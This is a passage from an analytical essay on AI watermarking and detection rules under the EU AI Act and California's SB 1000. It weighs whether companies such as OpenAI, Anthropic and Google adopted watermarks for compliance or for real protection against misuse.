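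The requirement due in February 2027 may be the most useful. Companies can meet it with a standard way for software to query their detectors, a readable signpost in the content that leads to the right detector, or a shared detector run by a consortium. Any of these would help people who don't know which company's tool to try, but none would help with unmarked content.

### What changed in California

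California's original Act applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed this threshold, so small developers now have to comply too, but they can use a suitable detector from another company instead of building their own. This could encourage more of them to adopt a shared watermark such as SynthID. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 33 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

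The new name suits the tools better because they only look for a mark. SB 1000 also excludes minor changes, such as cropping, resizing and color adjustment, from what counts as AI alteration. A detector should therefore be less likely to flag a real photo that a photographer has only cropped with an AI tool, though replacing the sky would presumably still count as alteration.

The penalties are small for a large company. TechInformed reported in August that the Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A company that offered no detector for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. That sum is unlikely to be the main reason Google or OpenAI complied, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

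From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to let users inspect information about a file's origin. This could matter more than another website where people upload files to check them, because few people leave a social network to check a picture. But it won't help with a screenshot unless the platform also looks for watermarks.

### How well the law explains the timing

The law explains well why developers introduced text watermarks. Anthropic says it introduced its watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act", and OpenAI describes its own as a response to the same law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all announced text watermarks between August and 2 December 2026, the day the EU's transition period ended.

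OpenAI's choice of regions is also consistent with a legal motive. It marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, where the law requires it, and marks images everywhere. California's law covers images but not text. According to Rijo, OpenAI says it is starting in one region so that it can learn from users.

Regulation may also have led Google to open its public site. The company revived its abandoned plan for one and opened it two months after the new rules took effect. Google says the site was the next step after testing, and both explanations could be true.

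The law explains image watermarks less well. Google began using SynthID in 2023, and OpenAI added Content Credentials to its images in early 2024. No law required either step at the time, although both companies knew that the EU was preparing rules. Users also had little reason to object to these marks, since they can't see them. Before the law required marks, then, companies adopted those that were unlikely to drive users away and delayed the one that might until their competitors were under the same obligation.

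### Cover or partial protection?

Critics think these tools are released for show. In a comment on Language Log's 2024 post, Gregory Kusnick wrote that AI companies were building "watermarking systems they know won't do any good" because they expected lawmakers to require them. The iMagazine column on Google's detector goes further, arguing that such a tool helps liars. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the milder criticism that news coverage treated Anthropic's watermark as a broad milestone for transparency when the policy is much narrower.

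The delays are the best evidence for the critics. OpenAI left a working watermark unused for about three years, and its internal documents mention the company's credibility. Also, no developer seems to have published a measurement of misuse before and after releasing a detector, although Google regularly announces how many items it has marked and how many checks have been run. A company that mainly wanted to reduce misuse would have good reason to measure it.

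Defenders reply that critics are judging the tools by a standard nobody set. In a guide for Brookings, Srinivasan argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion hard enough that people can identify most AI-generated content, and accepts that watermarks will mainly help with popular models and be of limited use when the stakes are high. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker's office likewise concedes that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation or fraud. Becker, who wrote SB 1000, wants to give voters and journalists one more way to check where something came from. In the same announcement, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the law, calls it a "landmark victory" for digital safety.

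The McConnell hoax supports the defenders, because the watermark gave fact-checkers much stronger evidence than they would otherwise have had. OpenAI's decision to withdraw a classifier that could harm innocent people also supports them, since leaving it online would have preserved the appearance of a safeguard. Some companies have also done more than their own compliance requires. Google released SynthID Text as open source in 2024, before the EU's rules applied, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain, according to Rijo. Open-sourcing these tools helps other developers watermark their models, although it also helps the two companies set the standard.

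The evidence supports the critics more on text and the defenders more on images. Text watermarks arrived late, under legal pressure, and most people still can't use the detectors. Image watermarks arrived earlier and have exposed hoaxes. In both cases companies may have had more than one motive, and a tool released to satisfy a regulator can still expose a fake.

Motives matter most where the law doesn't require marking or detection. If compliance is the main reason for text watermarks, OpenAI will probably keep them off by default outside the EU, and Anthropic may restrict its watermarks once it can. Companies would also have little reason to mark texts under 200 tokens, or to make their detectors better than regulators require.
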